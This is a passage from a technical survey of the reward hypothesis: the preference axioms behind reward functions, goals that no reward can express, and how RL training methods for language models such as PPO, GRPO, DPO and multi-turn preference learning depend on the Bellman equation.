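Temporal γ-indifference also provides a way to measure γ. Suppose we want the job seeker's discount factor for a year without work. We offer her two tickets:

- Ticket 1: with probability p, a year without work and then a job at 50. Otherwise, a job at 30 straight away.
- Ticket 2: with probability p, a year without work and then a job at 30. Otherwise, a job at 50 straight away.

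Let D be the difference in utility between the two jobs. Ticket 1 gains pγD over ticket 2 if the year without work comes first, and loses (1 − p)D if it does not. We adjust p until she is indifferent. Then pγ = 1 − p, so

γ = (1 − p)/p.

If she is indifferent at p = 5/9, then γ = 0.8. Indifference at p = 1/2 gives γ = 1, and indifference at p = 5/11 gives γ = 1.2. Both tickets carry the same chance of a year without work, so how much she dislikes that year cancels out, and we can find the discount factor separately from the reward.

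We can also test the axiom by repeating the question with jobs at 80 and 50. If her answer is p = 2/3, the same year without work has a discount factor of 0.5 for one pair of jobs and 0.8 for the other, which violates the axiom. Someone who becomes more cautious after a year without pay might answer this way. She still prefers 80 to 50 and 50 to 30 but ranks gambles among them differently, so comparisons of definite outcomes would not reveal the change.

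Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers all the rewards and discount factors from such judgements. It measures each step against gambles between the best and worst outcomes. To find γ, it compares taking a step once with taking it twice. If once is worth 10 and twice is worth 18, then 10 + 10γ = 18 and γ = 0.8. The algorithm assumes the axioms hold, so it cannot detect violations like the cautious job seeker's. It also fails for any step with a reward of 0, whereas comparing the two tickets still works.

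Short steps are a bigger obstacle. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. Yet in the ticket question, these discount factors correspond to p = 0.5025 and p = 0.5023, which nobody can tell apart. Asking about a block of 100 steps is easier, since the answers are about 0.73 and 0.71. Pitis likewise suggests asking people about effects that build up over a long run. Judges in preference training usually compare two definite clips and are not asked about odds.

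### Goals that no reward expresses

If a goal is just one particular policy, the reward hypothesis is almost trivially true, because a designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy recommends and −1 for any other action. The hypothesis becomes substantial when the designer wants to express more than a single policy.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which goals a designer can convey through a reward that depends only on the latest step. It covers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind, it identifies goals that no such reward can convey.

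One of their examples is an agent that should pick different actions in two rooms, though it does not matter which action it picks where. Suppose it visits both rooms whatever it does. Let LR stand for "left in the first room, right in the second". The acceptable policies are LR and RL. Rewards add up across the rooms, so

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR),

because each side contains every action in every room once. LR and RL cannot both be worth more than LL and RR if the two pairs have the same total. A more natural case is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

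In another example, the designer accepts only policies that would do the right thing in a room the agent can never reach. No reward can distinguish policies that differ only in that room, because they produce the same events.

Bowling and colleagues show which of their conditions each example violates. The unreachable room violates their assumption that policies with the same lottery over histories are equally good, and Pitis has an axiom with the same effect. The two-room goal violates temporal γ-indifference, since the better action in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first. Adding the first choice to the state would solve that problem. The case against the hypothesis therefore depends on what the designer may include in the state.

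Goals that no reward can express are common, at least in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient linear-programming method that finds a matching reward or shows that none exists.

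However, the reward may not transfer between environments. They prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who starts from desired behaviour therefore needs to know where the agent will work. Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a ranking of histories, but the designer then has to rank histories that may never occur.

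### Which premises remain in dispute

The step from axioms to rewards is now secure, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A revised version of the paper by Bowling and colleagues links to a proof of their main theorem written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. The 2023 conference version did not mention one. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) provides a Lean 4 proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on which all three results rely.

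Completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared, is open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks how we could compare values such as happiness and justice. In Chang's example, a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. The economist Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of people.

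A small improvement can show whether a judge is indifferent between two replies or has no view on which is better. Suppose one reply is kinder, the other is more accurate, and the judge finds neither better. We then correct a spelling mistake in the kinder one. An indifferent judge would now prefer it, so a judge who still finds neither better was not indifferent. A reward function gives each reply a number anyway, which sets a trade-off between kindness and accuracy that the judge never endorsed. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want to keep rewards, but they ask designers to notice what a reward commits them to and to stay open to other ways of stating goals.

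Independence is the other main target of critics, who cite a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Let a and b be the utilities of one and five million, and let nothing have utility 0. The first preference requires 0.11a > 0.10b, and the second requires the opposite. No utilities satisfy both inequalities, so no reward can represent both preferences.

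Designers also violate independence, without any paradox, when they limit an average. For example, a delivery firm might want the highest profit it can get with average emissions of at most 10.

| | Profit | Emissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 10 | yes |
| Plan B | 8 | 14 | no |
| Even chance of A or staying idle | 2.5 | 7 | yes |
| Even chance of B or staying idle | **4** | 9 | yes |

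Staying idle yields no profit and emissions of 4. The firm prefers A to B, but its preference reverses when each is mixed with idleness. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that such goals can also violate continuity. They conclude that such a goal does not always meet their conditions, but we could equally conclude that their conditions exclude a common and sensible way of stating a goal.

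Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that human goals might not be expressible as a reward because people are irrational. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that human behaviour departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that someone can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly, and that their theorem concerns only goals that people can state rationally.

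The reply works for a designer who writes out what an agent should achieve, but less well for a preference-trained system, where the judges' comparisons are the only record of the goal. If those comparisons violate the axioms, a developer cannot tell from them alone whether the judges have a coherent goal and made mistakes, or have no coherent goal.

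## Optimal policies without a reward function, 2023–2025

If a judge's preferences violate independence or continuity, no reward function represents them, but an agent may still be able to act optimally under them. Colaço Carr and colleagues worked out when this is possible, using a model called the Direct Preference Process. It has a fixed number of steps and finitely many observations and actions. The agent's next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. In a conversation, for example, the user's messages are the observations and the language model's replies are the actions. A single ranking of lotteries over whole trajectories defines the goal.

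A policy is optimal in this model if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur. The policy may use the entire history, so each history is in effect a separate state. The ranking therefore doesn't have to be memoryless, but the problem becomes very large. With two actions and two observations, there are more than a trillion histories after 20 steps.

### A complete ranking with no optimal policy

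Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee an optimal policy. In a counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, an agent goes left or right twice, and a fair coin lands after each move. The agent ranks lotteries by the average number of moves to the right, but whether more is better depends on the lottery:

- If every trajectory in the lottery begins with a left move and heads, more right moves are better.
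- Otherwise, fewer right moves are better.

At the start, tails is possible under every plan, so the second rule applies and the best plan is to always go left. Once the agent has gone left and the coin has landed heads, the first rule applies and the agent would rather go right, so no policy is best at both points. The variance score fails in the same way, because its best plan at the start is no longer best after the coin lands.

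Both failures come from mixing. After a left move and heads, going right ranks above going left, but mixing each option with what would have happened after tails reverses this ranking.

### Ruling out reversals

The repair is a condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

if A is at least as good as B, then "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

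The independence axiom also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

If a complete and transitive ranking is consistent, some policy is optimal, and it never needs to choose at random. Moreover, a policy is optimal if, at every history that can occur, no change to its next action alone would improve it. The proof works backwards:

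1. Suppose a lottery has several branches, and we replace one of them with something at least as good. The other branches together play the part of C, so the whole lottery is at least as good as before. We can repeat this for every branch.
2. After the last step there is nothing left to choose, so all policies tie.
3. Let π be a policy that no single change improves, and suppose it is at least as good as any other from all histories of t + 1 steps. Take a history h of t steps and a rival policy ρ. Let ρ choose the next action and then switch to π. No branch gets worse, so by step 1 this is at least as good as following ρ throughout.
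4. If ρ chooses its next action at random, the result is no better than taking the best of those actions for certain, again by step 1. No single action followed by π beats π itself. So π is at least as good as ρ from h, and the argument moves back one step.

A planner can construct such a policy by working backwards. When a reward function represents the ranking, the test for single changes becomes the Bellman equation.

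The test has to cover histories that the policy would never reach. The worker who judges a career by its worst year always earns 20. If her career lasts two years, no single change helps her on the path she follows. But if she had earned 50 in the first year, earning 50 again would be better than the 20 she plans, so her policy fails the test.

### Two goals that no reward expresses

Rewards in this model may depend on the whole history, so if they cannot express a goal, giving the agent a perfect memory of what it was rewarded for does not help. One such goal uses a second objective only to break ties, like the engineer's ranking of reactor repairs. For example, a drone operator might want the lowest chance of an injury and, if that is equal, the shortest delivery time.

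| Route | Chance of an injury | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Park | 0 | 30 minutes |
| School | 1% | 10 minutes |

The operator ranks the canal first, the park second and the school third, but ranks any lottery between the canal and the school below the park because it carries some risk of injury. No reward can express this ranking. Suppose we give the canal a utility of 1, the school 0 and the park a number in between, say 0.5. A lottery with a 90% chance of the canal and a 10% chance of the school is then worth 0.9 and beats the park. Raising the park's utility doesn't help, because a lottery with a small enough chance of the school would still beat it. The ranking violates continuity, but it satisfies independence and is therefore consistent, so an optimal policy exists.

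The other goal treats some event as unacceptable. Suppose a rail operator ranks plans with no chance of a collision by average travel time. Any plan that could lead to a collision ranks below all of these, and among such plans only the probability of a collision matters. (Colaço Carr and colleagues give a risky plan the score βeᵖ, where p is the probability of the event and β is a number below every utility. The formula works only if β is negative, because otherwise a higher risk would score better.)

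This ranking violates continuity and independence. A safe 40-minute journey beats a safe 60-minute one, but if we mix each with the same 1% chance of a collision, they tie. Consistency allows this. Suppose a train must pass a crossing with a 1% risk of collision and can then take a fast or a slow line, both safe. Judged from the start, the two plans tie. An optimal policy must also be best after the crossing, so it takes the fast line.

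Neither operator accepts any trade-off. The rail operator would accept a ten-hour delay to reduce the risk of a collision by one in a billion. A designer who finds that excessive does not have this kind of goal, and a reward with a large penalty for collisions may better describe what they want.

### Agents that see only part of the history

Most agents can't store their full history, so they act on features of it, such as the last few observations. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal exactly when all histories of the same length with the same features share at least one best action.

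For example, suppose a job seeker hates to accept a wage she once turned down, and she gets an offer of 30 in year two.

| Loss from accepting a refused wage | Refused in year one | Value of accepting 30 | Value of refusing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 45 | **51.5** |
| 12 | 50 | **57** | 50.6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | **56.5** | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | **57** | 55.8 |

If the loss is 12, an agent that sees only the year and the current offer can't be optimal, because the best action depends on which wage she refused. If the loss is 0.5, accepting is best whichever wage she refused, and the same is true of every other offer in years two and three. Her preferences still depend on history, but the agent can ignore the past and be optimal, because the past doesn't change the best action. Memoryless preferences are therefore a stronger condition than the agent needs.

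Applying this test directly requires already knowing the best actions, so Colaço Carr and colleagues give two sufficient conditions that are easier to check. First, the ranking must depend only on how often each combination of features and action occurs, with a weight for each date, and it must be complete, transitive and consistent over these frequencies. Second, the current features and action must determine the odds of the next observation, and together with that observation they must determine the next features. They acknowledge that the second condition is strong. A chatbot that remembers only the last ten messages violates it if the user's next question depends on an earlier one.

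These theorems show that optimal policies exist, but not that an agent can learn them from the data developers collect, which rarely include comparisons of lotteries.

### Replacing the sum of rewards

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the rewards but change how the agent combines them. Their method works for any summary that we can compute backwards, one reward at a time, while storing a fixed number of values. If nothing depends on chance, the summary τ for a given policy satisfies

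τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′)

where ▷ is the rule for adding one more reward at the front. At the end of the task, τ has a fixed starting value.

| Summary | Stored values | Value at the end | After adding reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | total S | 0 | r + γS |
| Discounted maximum | highest H | −∞ | max(r, γH) |
| Minimum | lowest L | +∞ | min(r, L) |
| Mean | length n, total S | 0, 0 | n + 1, S + r |

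To get the mean, the agent divides S by n at the end. The variance needs a third stored value, and the median is excluded because no fixed number of values is enough. The rule ▷ is an aggregator like Koopmans's, except that it may update several numbers at once. For the best policy, the equation becomes

τ\*(s) = best over a of [ r(s, a) ▷ τ\*(s′) ].

Tang and colleagues prove that the equation for a given policy has only one solution if ▷ is a contraction. The discounted sum and discounted maximum are contractions when γ is below 1. The plain minimum is not a contraction, and its equation can have many solutions, as in the saving example from Bloise and colleagues.

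The equation for the best policy also requires a policy that is best from every state. The theorem assumes that one exists without proving it, and for the mean there may be none. For example, an agent may be able to finish with either one step worth 6 or two steps worth 5 each.

| Continuation | Mean on its own | Mean after a first step worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | **6** | 3 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | **3.33** |

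The mean violates Mitten's monotonicity, so an agent that works backwards chooses the single reward of 6 and gets a mean of 3 instead of 3.33. Adding the number of steps and total reward so far to the state would solve this, but Tang and colleagues designed their method to avoid enlarging the state.

Chance causes another difficulty, because the average of the maximum reward can differ from the maximum of the average rewards. Suppose the first reward is 4 and the second is 0 or 10, depending on a coin toss. The average of the maximum is 7, but the maximum of the averages is 5. Tang and colleagues note that one of their algorithms optimises the maximum of the averages, which they also consider a legitimate goal, and they leave most of the theory with chance to future work. The average maximum is an expected utility, so an ordinary reward can express it if the state includes the highest reward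 so far. The agent then earns a reward equal to each increase in that maximum. The drone operator's goal is different because no reward can express it.

In experiments, how rewards were summarised strongly affected behaviour. In a simulated moon landing, agents that maximised the discounted maximum reward fired their thrusters aggressively, which made crashes more likely, while agents that maximised the minimum descended cautiously. Agents that maximised the discounted sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the attempt ended, because landings and crashes both bring extreme rewards. A one-legged robot that maximised the minimum stopped using its joints and fell over, because its lowest rewards usually came from the penalty for using them.

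Tang and colleagues also trained agents to invest in 11 sectors of the US stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. The goal was to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns.

| Method | Average Sharpe ratio in test years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that approximates changes in the Sharpe ratio | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Reward based on differences between steps | 0.48 | 0.79 |
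| Recursive aggregation | **1.12** | 0.92 |

Their method came first or close to first in eight of the ten test years, though its lead over the second-best method was less than one standard deviation. The Sharpe ratio, like the mean, violates monotonicity, so these results suggest that the method can work well in practice but do not show that it finds the best policy.

### Judges whose majority goes in a circle

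All of these methods assume transitivity. A group of judges can violate it even if every judge is transitive, as an example with three replies shows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | C | B | A |
| Judge 2 | B | A | C |
| Judge 3 | A | C | B |

Two of the three judges prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so no reply is best. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for each reply in every pair, although the true split is 67 to 33. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that formulas of this kind impose transitivity whether or not people's preferences are transitive.

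The game-based approach is to find a policy that no other policy beats. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers the reply from that player's policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. With finitely many replies, such a policy always exists if policies can choose replies at random. In the example, it picks each reply a third of the time. If it picked A half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always chose B would win 54% of the time.

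*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a penalty for moving far from a reference model. In each round, its algorithm blends the current policy with the reference model, then raises the probability of replies that tend to beat the blend. This is a form of self-play because one model supplies both players. After T rounds, the policy's distance from the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. Some other methods guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies from all rounds, which is awkward when each policy is a large model.

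Researchers have since extended the approach. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the model unchanged, draws N replies to a question and finds an equilibrium among them, using about N² comparisons. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to models that build an image in many small steps, and assumes that people care only about the final image.

An equilibrium over whole trajectories need not be recursive, however. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a conversation ends with reply C or lets the model choose between A and B. Once the model can choose, the judges favour B by two to one. Now compare the two plans from the start, with a separate coin toss for each:

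| Outcome of "choose A" | Outcome of "choose B" | Chance that a judge prefers the first |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 |
| A | C | 2/3 |
| C | B | 2/3 |
| C | C | 1/2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the plan to choose A wins 54% of the time. The equilibrium is to choose A when assessed from the start, but B when assessed after the toss. The cycle causes a violation of consistency, and the result depends on whether the developer asks judges to compare whole conversations or only the last reply.

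Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider the game too pessimistic, because it guards against the worst possible opponent. Their alternative improves one reply at a time. If the current reply is x, the next one is y with a probability proportional to

(probability of y under the reference model) × exp U(x, y)

where U(x, y) measures how strongly judges prefer y to x. As the process repeats, the probabilities of the replies settle down, and the guaranteed speed is higher the less the preferences cycle. With the three judges, let U be the share who prefer y minus one half. Each round then cuts the distance from the final probabilities to at most a sixth of what it was.

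If U is exactly the difference between two scores, there are no cycles, and reward-based training, the game and the chain all give the same policy. If cycles are weak, the game and the chain still nearly agree. The first round of each closely matches training on a reward equal to how strongly judges prefer a reply, on average, to replies from the reference model. Cycles start to matter in the second round. Koriyama and Liang confirmed the agreement in a simulation with 20 replies, but they generated the preferences randomly and so did not measure how strong cycles are among human judges.

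They also argue that the chain helps someone who keeps asking for new replies. Suppose judge 1 wants reply C. Drawing from the equilibrium takes three tries on average, while always moving to the reply that the majority prefers to the current one takes two. Showing the three replies in random order without repeats also takes two, so in this example the chain does no better than a method that ignores the judges' preferences.

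## Where language-model training relies on the Bellman equation, 2022–2026

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. The current state and the chosen token determine the next state. Randomness comes only from the model's own choices and from outside text, such as a user's reply or a program's output.

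Language-model training needs the axioms on preferences over time only if it uses the value of an unfinished text to judge a step. Some current methods do this, but many do not.

### Values for unfinished answers

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to follow instructions by fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then applying proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the value of the text so far. Each token incurs a penalty for departing from a reference model, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. Rafailov and colleagues find this contradictory, since the reward model treats the whole answer as one action while PPO treats each token as a separate action.

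*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes a discount factor of 1 as common practice for language models. With no discounting and a single score at the end, the Bellman equation for the current policy is simply

V(s) = E V(s′),

where the value of a finished answer is its score. The value of a half-written answer is then the average score the model would get by finishing it.

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three steps and gets a score of 1 for a correct answer. PPO can work out the credit for each step in two ways:

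| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit using the value after | Credit using the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | **−0.4** | **+0.2** |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 (final score) | +0.6 | +0.6 |

PPO can also mix the two. Bootstrapping means using the value after a step in place of the actual result, and the credit depends on the recursion only to the extent that PPO bootstraps. If the 0.4 is a mistake and the true value is 0.9, bootstrapping discourages a good second step, however many answers the model trains on. Credit based on the final score is safer because it uses only the value before the step, and an error there shifts the credit of every possible next step equally.

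### Comparing whole answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and credits every step of each answer with that answer's score minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and half the group is correct, every step of a correct answer gets +0.5 before the division. GRPO therefore does not use the Bellman equation, although averaging scores still assumes that they behave like utilities.

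After DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 model, open-source developers largely abandoned value models. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says they did so because value models take up memory, complicate the software and often make poor estimates. Kimi K2's training, like GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

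Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied how many answers went into each update and how heavily PPO bootstrapped.

| Weight PPO gives the final score when crediting the first token | Mathematics | Tasks in a computer terminal |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.01% | GRPO ahead from 1,024 answers per update | not tested |
| about 14% | level from 1,024 | level at 2,048 |
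| about 51% | level from 256 | level at 2,048 |

PPO generally did better with smaller updates. Larger updates average out noise but not the value model's errors, which is why GRPO overtook only the version of PPO that relied most on bootstrapping. The terminal results are less certain because each setting was trained only once.

### Long tasks in 2026

An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of turns, so each attempt takes a lot of compute, and GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the group of attempts with a single attempt and a value model. *Li2SAO* (2026) reports that GRPO did better than a lightweight version of this method on single-turn reasoning, but worse on multi-turn agent tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), however,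 uses GRPO by default for agents that can make up to 60 tool calls.

A system can have a value model without bootstrapping. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a terminal agent with 122 billion parameters, and a value model of the same size, on tasks that could run to 300 turns or more. The discount factor was 1, and the final score had full weight at every step. The value model predicts the final score from the transcript so far, but each step's credit is the actual score minus that prediction. Training raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such agents, from 49.4% to 64.0%.

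*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) solves a Bellman equation without a value model. The method runs eight attempts at a task and merges moments when the agent was in the same situation. Suppose one attempt goes from the hall to the kitchen and fails, and another goes from the garden to the kitchen and succeeds. Ignoring discounting, the kitchen then has a value of ½, and so does the hall, even though the only attempt that passed through the hall failed.

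On simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 96.1% of the time with this method and 77.7% with GRPO. Without the recursion, when the researchers merged similar situations but credited each visit only with the outcome of its own attempt, the model succeeded 93.0% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing similar situations, and the recursion added about three points.

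### Direct preference optimisation as a value function

DPO trains on pairs of whole answers and has no value model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it nevertheless satisfies a Bellman equation. Let π be the best policy when each departure from the reference model π_ref carries a penalty, and let k be the strength of that penalty. Then for every token a,

k ln[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

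When the equation is summed over an answer's tokens, the values in the middle cancel and the value at the end is 0, so the answer's total reward is V(prompt) plus the sum of the terms on the left. Two answers to the same prompt share V(prompt), so it cancels in the logistic formula. Only the token probabilities remain, and DPO fits those to the judges' choices between answers. The raw scores from which the model computes these probabilities then also serve as values for each possible next token.

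The cancellation requires two complete answers to the same prompt. If judges compare unfinished solutions, the values of the last states remain. Kim and colleagues point out that such terms matter once training assesses individual steps, and that earlier work largely overlooked them.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some set of token rewards. A DPO model's satisfying the Bellman equation is therefore no evidence that its judges' preferences have any particular structure over time.

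The token values can still be useful. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. A DPO model trained only on comparisons of whole summaries gave low rewards to the wrong words and left the rewards for the other words almost unchanged. This is only one example, but a search that kept the five most promising partial summaries also improved the model's win rate by 10–15%. Wider searches produced much longer and worse summaries.

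### Comparing whole conversations

A chatbot's reply can look bad on its own but lead to a good outcome. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a seller whose opening price seems too high but is part of a good strategy. They therefore have judges compare whole conversations that start from the same prompt. In their model, the state is the dialogue so far and an action is a complete reply.

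One extension of the game in which two policies compete for judges' approval scores a finished conversation by the chance that a judge prefers it to one produced by the opposing policy. The opponent always starts from the opening prompt, even when the agent is partway through its conversation.

This rule removes the conflict in the earlier example, where a coin toss either ends the conversation with reply C or lets the model choose between A and B. Suppose the opponent chooses B whenever it can, so half of its conversations end with C and half with B. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 42%, so A is the better choice both before and after the toss, although judges who compared only the last replies would prefer B to A by two to one. While the opponent stays fixed, every finished conversation has one score, and the value of an unfinished one is the average score it leads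 to. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy trained against itself in this way converges to an equilibrium, given a penalty for departing from a reference model.

### The full transcript as the state

A transcript contains every message, tool call and output in order. If a judge's ranking of lotteries over finished transcripts satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function, and we can reward each step with the change in utility it brings, as Bowling and colleagues described. These rewards add up to the utility of the finished transcript minus that of the prompt. The prompt's utility is the same for every answer, so stepwise optimisation with a discount factor of 1 finds what the judge ranks highest. This method needs the entire history, which is less of a problem for a language model because it already takes that history as input.

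Memorylessness holds automatically because each state is a transcript that includes its own history, so no state can have two different pasts. The argument also works without stationarity, the assumption that delaying two continuations leaves their ranking unchanged. A judge could rate a conversation by its worst and final moments, as the students in the cold-water experiment seem to have done, provided the judge treats gambles over those ratings coherently. The ranking must also stay the same while the agent works.

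The judge doesn't need to evaluate unfinished transcripts, because we can assign them any utilities and these cancel when the rewards are summed. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adding such differences in utility between successive transcripts to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If every unfinished transcript has the same utility as the prompt, the reward is zero until the end. The common practice of giving one final score without discounting therefore avoids the most disputed axioms about time.

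It does not avoid the axioms about risk. Yang and colleagues score an attempt by the number of automatic checks it passes, divided by 20, so passing 10 checks for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of passing 0 or 20. Someone whose software is useful only if it passes all 20 would prefer the gamble. Yang and colleagues chose this score because complete successes were too rare for the model to learn from, and an earlier run with pass-or-fail scores never improved on its starting point.

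Learning is also harder because long transcripts almost never repeat, so a value model has to generalise from similar ones. Ren and colleagues avoid this by merging states, but the judge's preferences must then be memoryless with respect to what the merged states contain.

### What discounting changes

Discounting breaks the argument because the utilities of unfinished transcripts no longer cancel. Consider two transcripts with three steps each, both starting from a utility of 0:

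| Utility after each step | Reward for each step | Plain sum | Sum with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 6 | 2, −1, 5 | **6** | 5.15 |
| 5, 5, 5.5 | 5, 0, 0.5 | 5.5 | **5.405** |

The judge prefers the first transcript, but the agent learns to prefer the second. The discounted total is 0.1 times the first utility, plus 0.09 times the second, plus 0.81 times the last. Numbers that we could previously choose freely now affect the result.

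When the agent is rewarded only at the end, discounting penalises longer attempts. Ren and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.98 per step, so a 50% chance of success after 10 steps is worth more (0.41) than certain success after 50 steps (0.36). Their Bellman equation would have only one solution even without discounting, because every recorded attempt ends. The discount factor therefore amounts to a preference for quick success, which the user may not share. The final credit also includes an undiscounted comparison of whole attempts, with a smaller weight.

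*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the average final result as the goal but allows each step's credit to shrink with the number of steps remaining. This can penalise a step that led to success. Suppose two attempts take the same action in the same state and both succeed, one after 5 more steps and the other after 30. With a discount factor of 0.98, their returns are 0.90 and 0.55. Measured against the average of the two, the action gets +0.18 in the shorter attempt and −0.18 in the longer one. *AdaStep* (2026) lists the timing of discounted rewards among the causes of such contradictions.

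### Histories the agent cannot see

Memorylessness becomes a restriction again when the agent sees only part of the transcript. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent inside software that compresses old messages, passes parts of a task to sub-agents and rewrites requests. One session can then produce several training examples with the same final result but different visible histories.

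Suppose a user says early on that the agent must not change the database, and a later summary leaves this out. A session in which the user never said this may have the same summary. The judge would rank the possible next steps differently in the two sessions, but the agent can't tell them apart. Memory kept outside the transcript causes a similar problem.

Merging situations carries the same risk. An agent that has to wash a pan and put it on the table may be in the kitchen with the pan clean or still dirty. If the merged state records only the kitchen, the comparison credits the agent's next move with progress the agent made earlier. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) identifies this problem and notes that adding context to each state leaves fewer attempts to compare.

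The KwaiKAT team also gives its value model information hidden from the agent, which may include later turns and the final result. Wei and colleagues note that extra information does not bias the credit if it is independent of the agent's current action, given the state. The final result fails this condition. A value model given the result of a passing attempt could predict the attempt's score exactly, so credit based on the final score would be 0 at every step.

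### Ratings of single turns

Adding up separate ratings for each turn assumes that a turn contributes the same amount whatever happens in the others. Lang and colleagues mention a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question. Asking for details may be better than answering directly, but a judge can't know this without seeing how the conversation continues. With invented ratings out of 10, the problem looks like this:

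| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Sum | Rating of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for details, then answer well | 3 | 9 | 12 | **8** |
| Guess, then correct the guess | 7 | 7 | **14** | 5 |

The sum also favours longer conversations, since five poor replies rated 3 each would score higher than both conversations. The KwaiKAT team adds penalties for local faults, such as failed tool calls and repeated text, whatever the final outcome. These penalties make sense if the faults are bad in themselves, but if the faults matter only because they tend to make the task fail, an agent that recovers from them is penalised for harm that never happened. The team limits this effect by giving the task's final result the highest weight.

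Developers may also train an agent for long conversations on scores learned from single replies. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher teaching a student a topic. One model learned from ratings of single replies by a judge instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Another learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Both used a reward model. The second won 55% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters and 82% when they had 3 billion. The students and judges were language models, so the experiment does not show how well people would rate single replies.

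The researchers also tried playing out the conversation after each of two replies and comparing the results, so that the judge didn't have to guess what would follow. Training on whole conversations still won 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the estimates became outdated because they measured how well the old policy would continue after each reply, and training then changed the policy.

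## When judgements depend on what happened earlier, 2019–2026

Suppose a patient rates the pain of a medical procedure from 0 to 10 at every moment, then scores the whole procedure by averaging the ratings of its worst and last moments, so a lower score is better. The students in the cold-water experiment seem to have judged in much the same way. The doctor can finish the procedure with two moments of pain rated 5 and then 4, or with two moments rated 8 and then 2.

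| Worst pain before the ending | Score with 5, then 4 | Score with 8, then 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | **4.5** | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | **5.5** |

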